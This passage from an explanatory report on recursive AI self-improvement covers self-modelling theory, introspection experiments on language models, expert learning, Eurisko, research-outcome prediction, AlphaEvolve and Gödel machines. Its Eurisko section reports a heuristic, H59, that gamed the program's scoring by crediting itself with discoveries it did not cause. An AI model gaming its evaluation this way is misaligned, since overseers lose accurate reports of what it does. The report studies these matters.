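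The theorem applies equally to an $f$ that improves programs and an $f$ that damages them. It also sets a small limit on improvement. Every mechanical rewriting procedure leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged, so none can improve the behaviour of every program. The procedure could still make that program faster, because $\simeq$ compares only outputs.

### Simulate, evaluate, modify

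Zhang and colleagues use these ideas to design a self-improving program. The program recovers its own source code and runs it in a simulator for at most $T$ steps. It then evaluates the record of that run and outputs a modified version of the code. If $f_T$ is the simulator, $V$ the evaluator and $M$ the procedure that makes changes, the successor of a program $x$ is

$$x' = M(V(f_T(x))).$$

The computer runs the successor, which treats itself in the same way, and so on. In a chess program, the simulated copy might play practice positions until its steps ran out. $V$ would score its play, and $M$ might replace the routine for endgames. $M$ could also replace itself, so the part of the program that makes improvements can be improved too. The number of steps is limited because a simulated copy that ran forever would stall the loop.

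The formula that they derive from Kleene's theorem doesn't quite describe this program. For a self-improving program $\omega$, they write

$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))},$$

which means that $\omega$ computes the same function as its modified successor. Taken strictly, the modification would then change nothing about what the program does. The design needs the other form of the theorem, in which a program outputs the result of working on its own source code. In their appendix they describe a program of that kind, with a stored description of its working parts like von Neumann's tape, so the slip is repairable.

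To compare real AI systems with this design, they list four functional properties:

1. Self-modelling: the system can build an internal model of its own computation.
2. Self-simulation: it can run that model on hypothetical inputs to predict its own behaviour.
3. Self-evaluation: it can compare the predictions with what it actually does and find discrepancies.
4. Self-modification: it can change how it operates to reduce those discrepancies.

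The last property is an odd account of improvement. A chess novice who correctly predicts that she will lose every rook endgame has no discrepancy to correct. A system could also make its predictions come true by becoming simpler. Something else has to define better performance, and in the formal design that is $V$.

They then propose an "introspection threshold", by analogy with von Neumann's. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification on its own only if its initial program has the self-simulating design. In a looser version, AI systems below some level of self-modelling accumulate errors and stall, while those above it keep improving.

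Their proofs are narrower. One theorem is that a program of this kind can turn into any other program through a finite series of working versions. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that tries all possible texts in order of length until it finds the target. This shows what the program could become, but not that it would find anything good in a reasonable time.

Conversely, another theorem shows that if a finite system receives no copy of its code from outside and can work out and make any chosen edit to any part of itself, it must have a stored description of its body and some means of expanding that description. The paper also shows that a version of the design matches the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

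The threshold is still an analogy. Zhang and colleagues say they have no numerical measure of it for language models, and that the right architecture would not guarantee rising performance. The necessity theorem is also about systems that can make every possible edit, and a system might improve for a long time without that ability.

The analogy with von Neumann is strained too. They place random mutation in his degenerative regime, below the threshold, because the system doesn't compute the changes. Yet von Neumann's machine evolves through random mutation, as they explain earlier in the paper. For him, the important thing was the ability to copy a description, whether or not anyone had chosen the changes.

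They judge that current language models show only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. An agent's scaffold is ordinary text, so Kleene's theorem applies to it directly. They argue that weights, being numbers, allow only approximate self-description, with errors that grow from one cycle to the next. This is unconvincing, because a file of weights is a finite string of bits that any computer can copy exactly. They point out, more convincingly, that a model has far too many weights to read at once, and that nobody has shown that deployed models can read or control their own weights.

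### Predicting one's own answers

Introspection usually means getting information about one's own internal processes from those processes, rather than from outside observation or training text. It is hard to test in language models because their training text contains many self-descriptions by people and, more recently, by AI systems. A model's correct statement that it is bad at long multiplication may only repeat its training text.

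In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by giving another model the same information. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its response to a prompt would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They did not let either model write out its reasoning before answering.

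On kinds of prompt that neither model had trained on, Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

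Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about itself. This changed its behaviour on other prompts. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

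They suspect that the model works out the start of its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed when the answer would be long, as when the model had to predict the main character's name in a story it would write. Llama's advantage at predicting itself also vanished when they asked whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

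*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training and tendencies may each find their own behaviour easier to predict without either having special access to itself, which would also explain the main result. In the same way, people can often guess what a close friend would order in a restaurant by thinking about what they would order themselves. Testing both directions rules out the possibility that one model is simply the better predictor, but not this explanation. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the paper's experiment compared 21 models' stated judgements of sentences with the probabilities they gave those sentences. Models predicted their own grammatical judgements no better than equally knowledgeable models did, and agreement depended on how similar two models were overall.

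How far language models can model themselves is still an open question. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outside observer could infer, and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to act. But success did not carry over easily from one model or task to another. A seed AI would need to know itself well on whatever task it was trying to improve, so such patchy access would be of little use to it.

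### Noticing a planted concept

Another approach is to change something inside a model and test whether it can report the change. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and unlike the weights, they change with every token. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models as they read a request to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted their average activations for other words. The difference is a rough pattern for the concept of dust. Lindsey added this pattern to a model's activations in a different conversation, in which the model was told that researchers might inject a thought and was asked whether it detected one.

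An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings, with the pattern added about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing, the publicly released models never claimed to detect a thought.

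Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes by asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The same patterns produced no extra yeses. Another prompt asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which let it mention the planted word without claiming a detection. The model still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials. But the ability depended heavily on the set-up. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection.

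In one failure, the model denied detecting any thought after the pattern for "ocean" was added, then wrote, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern was clearly affecting its output, but the model's report about itself was wrong. At high strengths, the concept dominated the answers and they broke down.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. Aisa, Yudkowsky's imaginary AI, would need a similar ability to keep track of which methods it had used, though a whole method is much harder to recognise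 than a stray word.

Researchers have since reproduced the basic effect in models with public weights. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied any injection in its answers, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed that the injection had registered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment by Rivera and Africa that raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%, on concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms. Training can therefore greatly improve this skill, but Zhang and colleagues note that models trained to detect such injections still failed to resist them.

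It is less clear what exactly the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's set-up "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a condition in which the activations were unaltered but the prompt was odd, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classed this as an injected thought too. When the options included a manipulated prompt, Llama scored near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

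Detecting that something is odd wouldn't by itself explain how a model names the right concept. But the injected pattern also makes the model more likely to say the word, so the two effects together might produce a convincing report without any inspection of internal states. Singh and colleagues could not test this on Claude Opus 4.1, because outsiders have no access to its activations. They don't claim that models lack introspection, only that the existing tests can't establish it.

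They found a simpler problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. Ordinary classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models. In one test, the labels measured how strongly a model held to a known fact against a false claim in the prompt. A classifier that saw only a pair of names, such as France and Rome, predicted Gemma 3 27B's labels correctly 57% of the time, while Gemma itself was right 48% of the time.

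### What an outside observer can read

Interpretability researchers study a model from outside and try to explain what it is doing from its weights and activations. One of their basic tools is the probe, a simple classifier trained to extract a particular piece of information from the activations.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's reports about itself with a probe. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Early in training, the model did no better than guessing, while the probe was right 98.3% of the time. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%. These figures are for a strong disturbance to an early layer. When they disturbed a slightly later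 layer, the fully trained base model was right only 37.7% of the time.

The probe found the disturbance 37.2% of the time even before training, when the model's weights were random. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to read without any special ability to look inward, so finding it is weak evidence of a broader self-model. Finding the trace also doesn't require understanding what the network does with it. Rubin and colleagues caution that the model may not base its answer on the features the probe uses.

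Ferrando and colleagues went further in a 2025 study described by Zhang and colleagues. They found internal features that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't, and strengthening or weakening these features changed how often the model made things up. This is closer to what an improver needs, because it connects a measurable fault to an adjustable part of the network.

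Zhang and colleagues also cite 2026 work at Anthropic by Gurnee and colleagues, who identified a "J-space" inside language models. They describe it as a shared workspace where a model can reason in several steps, monitor itself and recognise risks before producing any output. If that holds up, researchers would know where to look for some of a model's unspoken reasoning. They could then see what the model is working on at a given moment, but to make it learn better they would still have to find out which weights produce the reasoning and how training shaped them.

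Models' own accounts of how they work cannot yet replace this research. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the methods they use, even for calculations.

### Studying a copy

An AI may not need introspection, or any special access to its own thoughts as they happen, to build a self-model. With a copy of its weights and enough computers, it could run the copy on a million problems and record which ones it fails. It could also stop the copy at any token, switch off one component and run the same passage again. Human researchers already study models in this way.

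Zhang and colleagues accept that a system doesn't need the self-describing structure if it receives its code from outside, but they consider such a system dependent on external support. This dependence matters for control, because the people who supply the access can withdraw it, but it has little effect on how fast the system improves. Every program that reads a file depends on an operating system, and nobody expects this to stop it from improving. In their own design, the program recovers its source code and watches a simulation of it, which is also closer to studying a copy than to introspection in the usual sense.

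Song and colleagues propose a stricter standard for introspection, which requires it to be more reliable than observation by a third party or to use less compute. Outside observation has been more reliable so far. The probe beat OLMo's reports in the main comparison, and Binder and colleagues concede that anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it. Introspection may still use less compute, since a model that could detect its own guessing in the middle of a task would not need a second copy and a trained probe to do so.

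An AI could also keep its self-model as a written record of its abilities and typical failures. Zhang and colleagues warn that such records leave out most of what the system does, so a change that looks good on the record may damage something it omits. For example, a chess program that tracked only its wins might speed up its opening play without detecting that its endgames had become worse.

The takeoff argument also requires an AI to predict what a change to itself will do before making it, which none of these experiments tested. When Binder and colleagues altered GPT-4o's behaviour, the model made its new predictions after the extra training had already changed it. An AI that can experiment on copies of itself can skip the prediction, make the change and measure the result. This might take minutes for an edit to a scaffold, but a new training method could need a full training run. A good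 self-model would save time by ruling out bad changes in advance, especially where trials are slow and most candidate changes are bad.

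## How a system finds a change worth making

A good self-model would save a system from testing bad changes, but the system would still need a way to come up with good ones. It could study how it works, as people study chess or medicine, and become an expert on what improves it. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala uses research on human experts to ask how much better than people AI could become, and how quickly.

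Sotala retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was oddly quiet, and hotter than it should have been from a small kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor collapsed into a basement he hadn't known about, where the main fire was burning. At first he attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception.

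According to Sotala, the lieutenant had learned what kitchen fires are usually like and noticed that this one didn't fit. Besides this pattern recognition, experts use mental simulation to work out how a situation arose or what an action would do. With more time, the lieutenant might have pictured a fire under the floor.

An AI could use both on itself. It might recognise that a failed task resembles earlier ones in which its notes had grown too long, then simulate what would happen if it shortened them. Sotala expects AI to have a large advantage in simulation. An early preprint of his paper (2016) cites Klein's estimate that people can handle only about three causal factors and six steps at once. An explicit simulation is also easier to correct. One professor's forecast of Poland's move to a market economy predicted that unemployment would rise faster than it did. The government had been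 slower to close unproductive plants than it had promised, and he could add that reluctance to his model.

### When experience produces expertise

Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well, while stock brokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform badly. A weather forecaster repeatedly makes the same kind of prediction and soon learns whether each one was right. An intelligence analyst may face a different kind of question each time and never learn the answer.

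Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to reconcile research on experts' mistakes with research on their skill. They concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. The field must have "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues" and later events, or between those cues and the results of possible actions. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well. Poker also meets it, despite the luck involved, because good moves reliably improve a player's chances. The long-term future of politics is so unpredictable that no amount of practice would help an expert forecast it.

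### Learning faster, and Hibbard's objection

Sotala argues that an AI could greatly improve its own ability to learn. People who learn quickly tend to have larger working memories, control their attention better and notice more of their own errors. In one study of children learning instruments, some played a piece with far fewer mistakes the second time. Slower learners seemed either not to notice their mistakes or to forget them before the next attempt. Sotala thinks researchers could improve the equivalent abilities in an AI through theory and "in-house experiments", without collecting much new data from the world. The AI might then learn from far fewer examples than a person needs.

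Sotala also sees no sign that extra intelligence stops being useful within the human range. In a long-running American study of gifted young people, 20% of the group's bottom quarter and 32% of its top quarter later earned doctorates, compared with about 1% of the general population. But doctorates also depend on schooling and ambition, and the study can't show what happens beyond the human range. Sotala accepts that returns probably diminish sharply at some point, but says nobody knows where.

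Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely. Following Matt Mahoney, he treats intelligence as a product of both computing resources and knowledge. He expects the first human-level AI to use enormous resources fairly efficiently, which leaves little room for explosive gains from computing. Acquiring knowledge requires interaction with the world, which limits how fast it can grow.

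The point about efficiency is weak, because a system can beat its rivals by being more efficient and still be far from the limit. The point about knowledge is better, and Sotala answers it by arguing that a learner can get feedback from records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move, then look it up. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from records of human games and from playing itself. An AI could test its predictions about people against videos and online forums. Sotala concedes that physics would probably need new experiments, but he thinks an AI could learn mathematics and software security largely from existing material, and might start with those.

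This works where somebody has already recorded the answers. A published chess game includes the next move, but no archive contains the result of a training method that nobody has tried. An AI that invents such a method has to test it. It can run the test on a computer, without waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, but the test still takes computing time. So for self-improvement, Hibbard's limit depends mostly on how long these experiments take and how much they cost.

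In the preprint, Sotala considered it plausible that AI could come to dominate within days or weeks. Sotala dropped this claim from the revised paper and concluded that the speed would depend on how quickly better algorithms and hardware became available.

### Can a system become an expert on itself?

Sotala does not apply Kahneman and Klein's conditions to the task of predicting which changes to a system's own algorithm will help, so doing so here is an inference from his sources. Whether the task meets the conditions seems to depend on the kind of change.

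A system has many possible cues for what to change. Error logs show which tasks failed and how, while execution traces record the steps a program took. Training curves show how a model's errors fell during training. The system can also keep a record of earlier changes, including those it rejected. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, already reads its logs to choose its next edit.

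From all this, the system needs to produce a ranked list of candidate changes. Here is a made-up example:

| Candidate change | Chance it helps | Gain if it does | Computing hours to test | Expected gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry failed web searches | 60% | 1 point | 2 | 0.3 |
| Shorten old notes before each task | 30% | 3 points | 30 | 0.03 |
| Use a new training method | 10% | 20 points | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

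The last column is the chance of success times the gain, divided by the hours. The new training method ranks lowest on this measure, although its expected gain of 2 points is the largest. A system that always chose the top-ranked change would spend its time on small repairs to its scaffold. Finding a new training method that worked would take ten tests on average, or 100,000 hours. Better judgement that doubled the chance of success would halve those hours.

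Good judgement is hardest to acquire where it would help most. Scaffold edits give an agent excellent practice, because it can try a thousand of them and get a score for each within minutes. However, if the agent solves about half of a set of 100 tasks, luck alone typically moves its score by around five points, which would hide a one-point gain. A system testing new training methods gets far fewer attempts and waits much longer for each result. It can practise on small models, but then it has to learn which results carry over to large ones.

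Each change an AI keeps also alters the system it is trying to predict, whereas a weather forecaster can improve without changing the weather. The AI might have recorded that longer prompts helped its last twenty versions, but the next version might handle information differently and do better with short ones. The AI therefore comes close to meeting the conditions for expertise with frequent small edits, but probably not with rare, large changes.

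### Eurisko, a program with rules about its rules

Eurisko, which Yudkowsky offered in 1999 as an example of a program improving itself, was designed to learn this kind of expertise. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built it at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after an earlier program called AM. Using about 250 fixed heuristics, AM explored elementary mathematics and arrived at prime numbers, but then its discoveries became less and less interesting. Lenat concluded that heuristics suited to simple sets and arithmetic didn't suit the concepts AM had reached, and AM had no way to make new heuristics.

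Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record with named slots, including slots for its conditions, actions and worth. It stored mathematical concepts and spaceship parts in the same format, so a heuristic could examine and rewrite another heuristic just as it could a spaceship part. One heuristic was roughly that if a method is useful only occasionally, the program should try more specialised versions of it. This heuristic was itself useful only occasionally, so Eurisko could try more specialised versions of it too. The program worked through a list of tasks, starting with the most promising, and adjusted the worth of its heuristics according to what they had produced. In this report's terms, the heuristics were Eurisko's improver, and Eurisko could change them.

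Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981 in a tournament of the Traveller role-playing game, in which players designed fleets of warships within a fixed budget. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles and arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and heavily armed. Lenat won with it against human players who had built more conventional fleets. He won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules, and then stopped entering. Eurisko also learned a general rule from the game, that the best value for a design feature was usually near an extreme but not at it. It also produced a design for a three-dimensional circuit component.

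Lenat looked over Eurisko's results, discarded poor ideas and steered it towards promising ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. His own reports are the main evidence for what Eurisko did, and critics had already found that his published account of AM didn't fully match the program.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program's scoring went wrong. One new heuristic, H59, quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth, but when Lenat's team examined it, they couldn't see what made it so valuable. They found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and the scoring counted each of these as a success for H59. Heuristics could modify the rest of the program, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat put a small part of the code where they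 couldn't modify it.

Another heuristic was a rule that every heuristic Eurisko had created was bad and should be deleted. Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first, which stopped the deletions.

H59 shows that a record of past changes can mislead a system even when every entry describes a real event. The discoveries credited to H59 did happen, but H59 didn't cause them. A system can check whether a heuristic contributes by switching it off and measuring whether discoveries become rarer, but that takes a separate experiment for each heuristic, and more if heuristics work only in combination.

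Eurisko's new heuristics eventually stopped leading to many more, and people had to supply new concepts when it moved to a new subject. Lenat and John Seely Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, explain part of the difficulty. AM represented mathematical ideas as short programs in the language Lisp. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small change to one of these programs often produced another meaningful idea. Small changes to a heuristic written as a long program usually produced nonsense. Lenat's slots made useful variations easier to reach, but he had designed them himself.

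Lenat later gave more weight to missing knowledge as the reason Eurisko stalled. He concluded that a program learns mainly at the edge of what it already knows, and that Eurisko knew too little about the world to keep finding new material. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models have since made up much of this shortage by learning from enormous amounts of text, so Eurisko's stall is weak evidence that a modern system would run out of ideas in the same way. More knowledge wouldn't fix the problem with H59, which has nothing to do with common sense.

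### Predicting which idea will win

A modern system could learn from far more experiments than Eurisko ran, including other people's. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They then added a program that searched for related papers and tested the system on another 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea that had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

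The fine-tuned system chose correctly 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and the other leading models tested were also near chance. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are poor evidence about models in late 2026.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers who specialised in language technology. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), so changing a few of the pairs could have narrowed the gap considerably. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues picked the best after seeing the results.

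If the experts' score is typical, experience in AI research seems to produce little foresight, much as in stock picking. But the 77% suggests that written descriptions of ideas contain useful cues. Researchers may see too few results, too slowly, to learn these cues, whereas a model can study 6,000 results in a single round of training.

The cues could also be shortcuts. Published papers mostly compare a new method with older ones, and researchers seldom publish a new method that loses, so a system could score well by favouring novelty. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as favouring more specialised methods, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time where the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% where it favoured the loser. So the system relies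 partly on such features but doesn't depend on any one of them, though Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other shortcuts.

Their most realistic test used unpublished ideas, about half of them from an AI. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. If the figure holds up, using the system to choose which ideas to implement would save a laboratory a lot of work, though it would still have to test the ideas it chose.

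*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models, with 8 billion weights, for a similar task. It takes its pairs from public benchmark leaderboards, which provide plenty of data but usually compare methods from different papers. Wen and colleagues avoided such comparisons because a difference in set-up, such as how researchers prepared the data, can decide which method wins.

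Neither paper has a model predict the effect of a change to itself. The skill may carry over to that case, since many of the ideas are about language models, but the more a system changed, the less it would resemble the models in its training examples.

### AlphaEvolve and cheap trials

When trials take little time and computing power, a system can get by with much worse predictions. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically. AlphaEvolve gives a model some earlier versions with their scores, prompts it for an edit, and runs the edited program. Good versions go into a database and become examples for later attempts. A faster, cheaper model supplies many of the ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.

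One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved is used to train Gemini itself. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The chips can't hold a whole grid in their fastest memory, so a program divides it into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the grid's shape. Human experts had written rules for choosing the tile size. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules by timing candidates on real chips. It used grid shapes from actual work and held back half of them to check the final result. Tile size affects how long a multiplication takes but not its result, so the evaluator only had to measure time.

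Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the new rules made this operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving is much smaller because the operation takes up only about a twentieth of training time. On a three-month run, 1% is nearly a day. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had taken engineers months.

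These are DeepMind's figures for its own product, but the result is a real case of an AI speeding up the training of the kind of model it runs on. The change frees some computing time, which DeepMind could spend on a better model or on something else, but it does not by itself make the next Gemini better at finding changes. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say they take months to feed into the next AlphaEvolve.

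AlphaEvolve also succeeded under unusually good conditions. It could quickly time the multiplication with each candidate rule, so it could keep a faster rule without an explanation of why it worked.

### Patterns and causes

Wen and colleagues' system may also lack an understanding of why one idea beats another. It reached 77% accuracy after training only on which idea had won, without explanations. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, keeping only those that led to the right answer, accuracy fell to about 48%, slightly below its level before any fine-tuning. They suspect that the explanations were poor, because a model that predicts at chance can give a bad reason for a correct guess. The experiment shows that a system can learn to pick the better idea without being able to explain well why it is better, but it doesn't show that causal understanding is useless.

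For a small change, this may be enough. The fire lieutenant got his crew out safely without knowing that the fire was in the basement, though he would have needed to know that to put it out.

A simple calculation shows how the same thing can happen in training. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves a network's weights. Suppose a single weight starts at distance 1 from its best value, and each step moves it towards that value by the learning rate $\eta$ times the remaining distance. After $n$ steps, the remaining distance is

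$$|1-\eta|^n.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance after ten steps is about 0.35. With a rate of 0.2 it is 0.11, and with 0.3 it is 0.03. A system that studied only these results would learn that a higher learning rate is better. If it tried 0.4 next, the distance would shrink again, as it expected.

Suppose it then jumped to 2.1. Each step would move the weight past its best value and leave it 10% further away than before. After ten steps, the distance would be about 2.6, which is worse than no training. The earlier results give no sign of this, because none of those steps overshot. A system that knew that higher rates had helped because each step was stopping short could work out that any rate above 1 overshoots and any rate above 2 moves the weight further away.

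With one weight and ten steps, trying 2.1 and seeing it fail takes almost no time or compute. Real networks have billions of weights that affect one another, and nobody can calculate the safe limit so easily. A system that knows only the pattern can still improve by making small changes and measuring after each one. This is harder when a change can't be broken into small steps, such as replacing the whole training method, because past results may not predict the outcome and a single test can take months.

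## How a system can tell whether a change is an improvement

A system can try to prove that a change will help, or it can make the change and test the result. A proof is conclusive if its assumptions are true, but finding one is harder than running a test. Test results depend partly on luck, and a system can sometimes pass a test without doing the task the test is meant to measure.

### A machine that waits for a proof

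The Gödel machine is the fullest version of the proof-based approach. It rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), describes how it would work.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The designers also supply axioms, statements the machine can assume without proof. These describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources computation uses, and what the designers know about the environment. They also describe the machine's initial code, which the machine can store using the same trick as a quine.

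Another axiom defines the goal as a utility function, a number for the machine to maximise. Schmidhuber's typical example is

$$u(s,\mathrm{Env}) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s,\mathrm{Env}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state at the present time $t$, $\mathrm{Env}$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward it receives at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of its life. $E_\mu$ is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. So the utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now on.

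1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives the shorter ones more time. These programs can extend a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording something they have read in the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't get in.
2. Such a program also writes a candidate rewrite.
3. The searcher checks whether the program has proved that running the candidate at some future time $t_1$ has higher utility than not running it:

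$$u[\text{switch at } t_1] > u[\text{don't switch at } t_1].$$

4. If it has, and $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine runs the candidate at $t_1$. The candidate can replace all the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of waiting, because a machine that doesn't switch will go on searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose one rewrite would double the machine's speed but stop it from finding one a minute later that would triple its speed. If the machine will run for long enough, the inequality is false for the first rewrite, so a machine with sound axioms can't prove it. This is why Schmidhuber calls any rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal". The left-hand side likewise includes the value of all the later rewrites that the new software will make, so the machine needs no separate procedure for improving how it improves itself.

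The proof shows that a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to waiting for whatever this particular searcher would find later. The theorem still holds if the searcher never proves anything useful and the machine never changes its original software.

### Why nobody uses it

Some of these proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with a long set-up phase, in a world where it earns rewards by repeatedly pressing a lever. A short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever. The machine also only needs to show which utility is higher, without calculating either exactly. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worth the moment the change takes.

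Harder proofs can take Schmidhuber's searcher too long to find. If some proof-writing program would find a proof in $f$ steps, the searcher needs at most $1/P$ times $f$ steps, where $P$ is the share of the search time that the program gets. For a program of 100 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities, $P$ is $2^{-100}$, so $1/P$ is about $10^{30}$. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would take around 40,000 years, even if the program needed only one step. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to prove that the change was worthwhile. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this kind of search theoretically optimal but "not computationally feasible in practice".

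Nobody knows how to write suitable axioms either. To approve a change to a language model's training data, a Gödel machine would have to prove how the change affects billions of weights, and then how useful people will find the resulting answers. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI's recent success came after researchers moved from logic-based systems to statistical learning. It is very hard to prove anything about how a large statistical system will behave.

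Engineers adopt a new training method because models trained with it score better, usually without any proof that it helps. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's argument that we shouldn't worry about rewrites a Gödel machine can't prove useful, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". The machine could also reason from experiments, but only if its axioms connected the test results to its future rewards. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents that rewrite their own code today rely on benchmarks instead of proofs.

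### No evaluator can judge every program

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no evaluator can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program meets a given standard of performance. Their proof uses Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs can determine about other programs, but a chess example shows why their conclusion is true.

Any evaluator that always gives an answer about whether a program plays chess well must sometimes be wrong. Suppose a new program first runs some other program, $Q$, and then plays like a strong chess program if $Q$ finishes. If $Q$ runs forever, the new program never makes a move. An evaluator that could always tell whether the new program plays well could therefore always tell whether $Q$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every $Q$.

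A system doesn't have to be able to assess every possible change to keep improving itself. It can reject the changes it can't assess and still improve, as long as it finds enough good ones among the rest. It can also use tests that are certain to finish. For example, an evaluator can give the new program five minutes per move, play 1,000 games against it and count the wins, which always produces an answer about those games. Schmidhuber similarly points out that Rice's theorem covers infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number in its lifetime.

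### Trusting a successor

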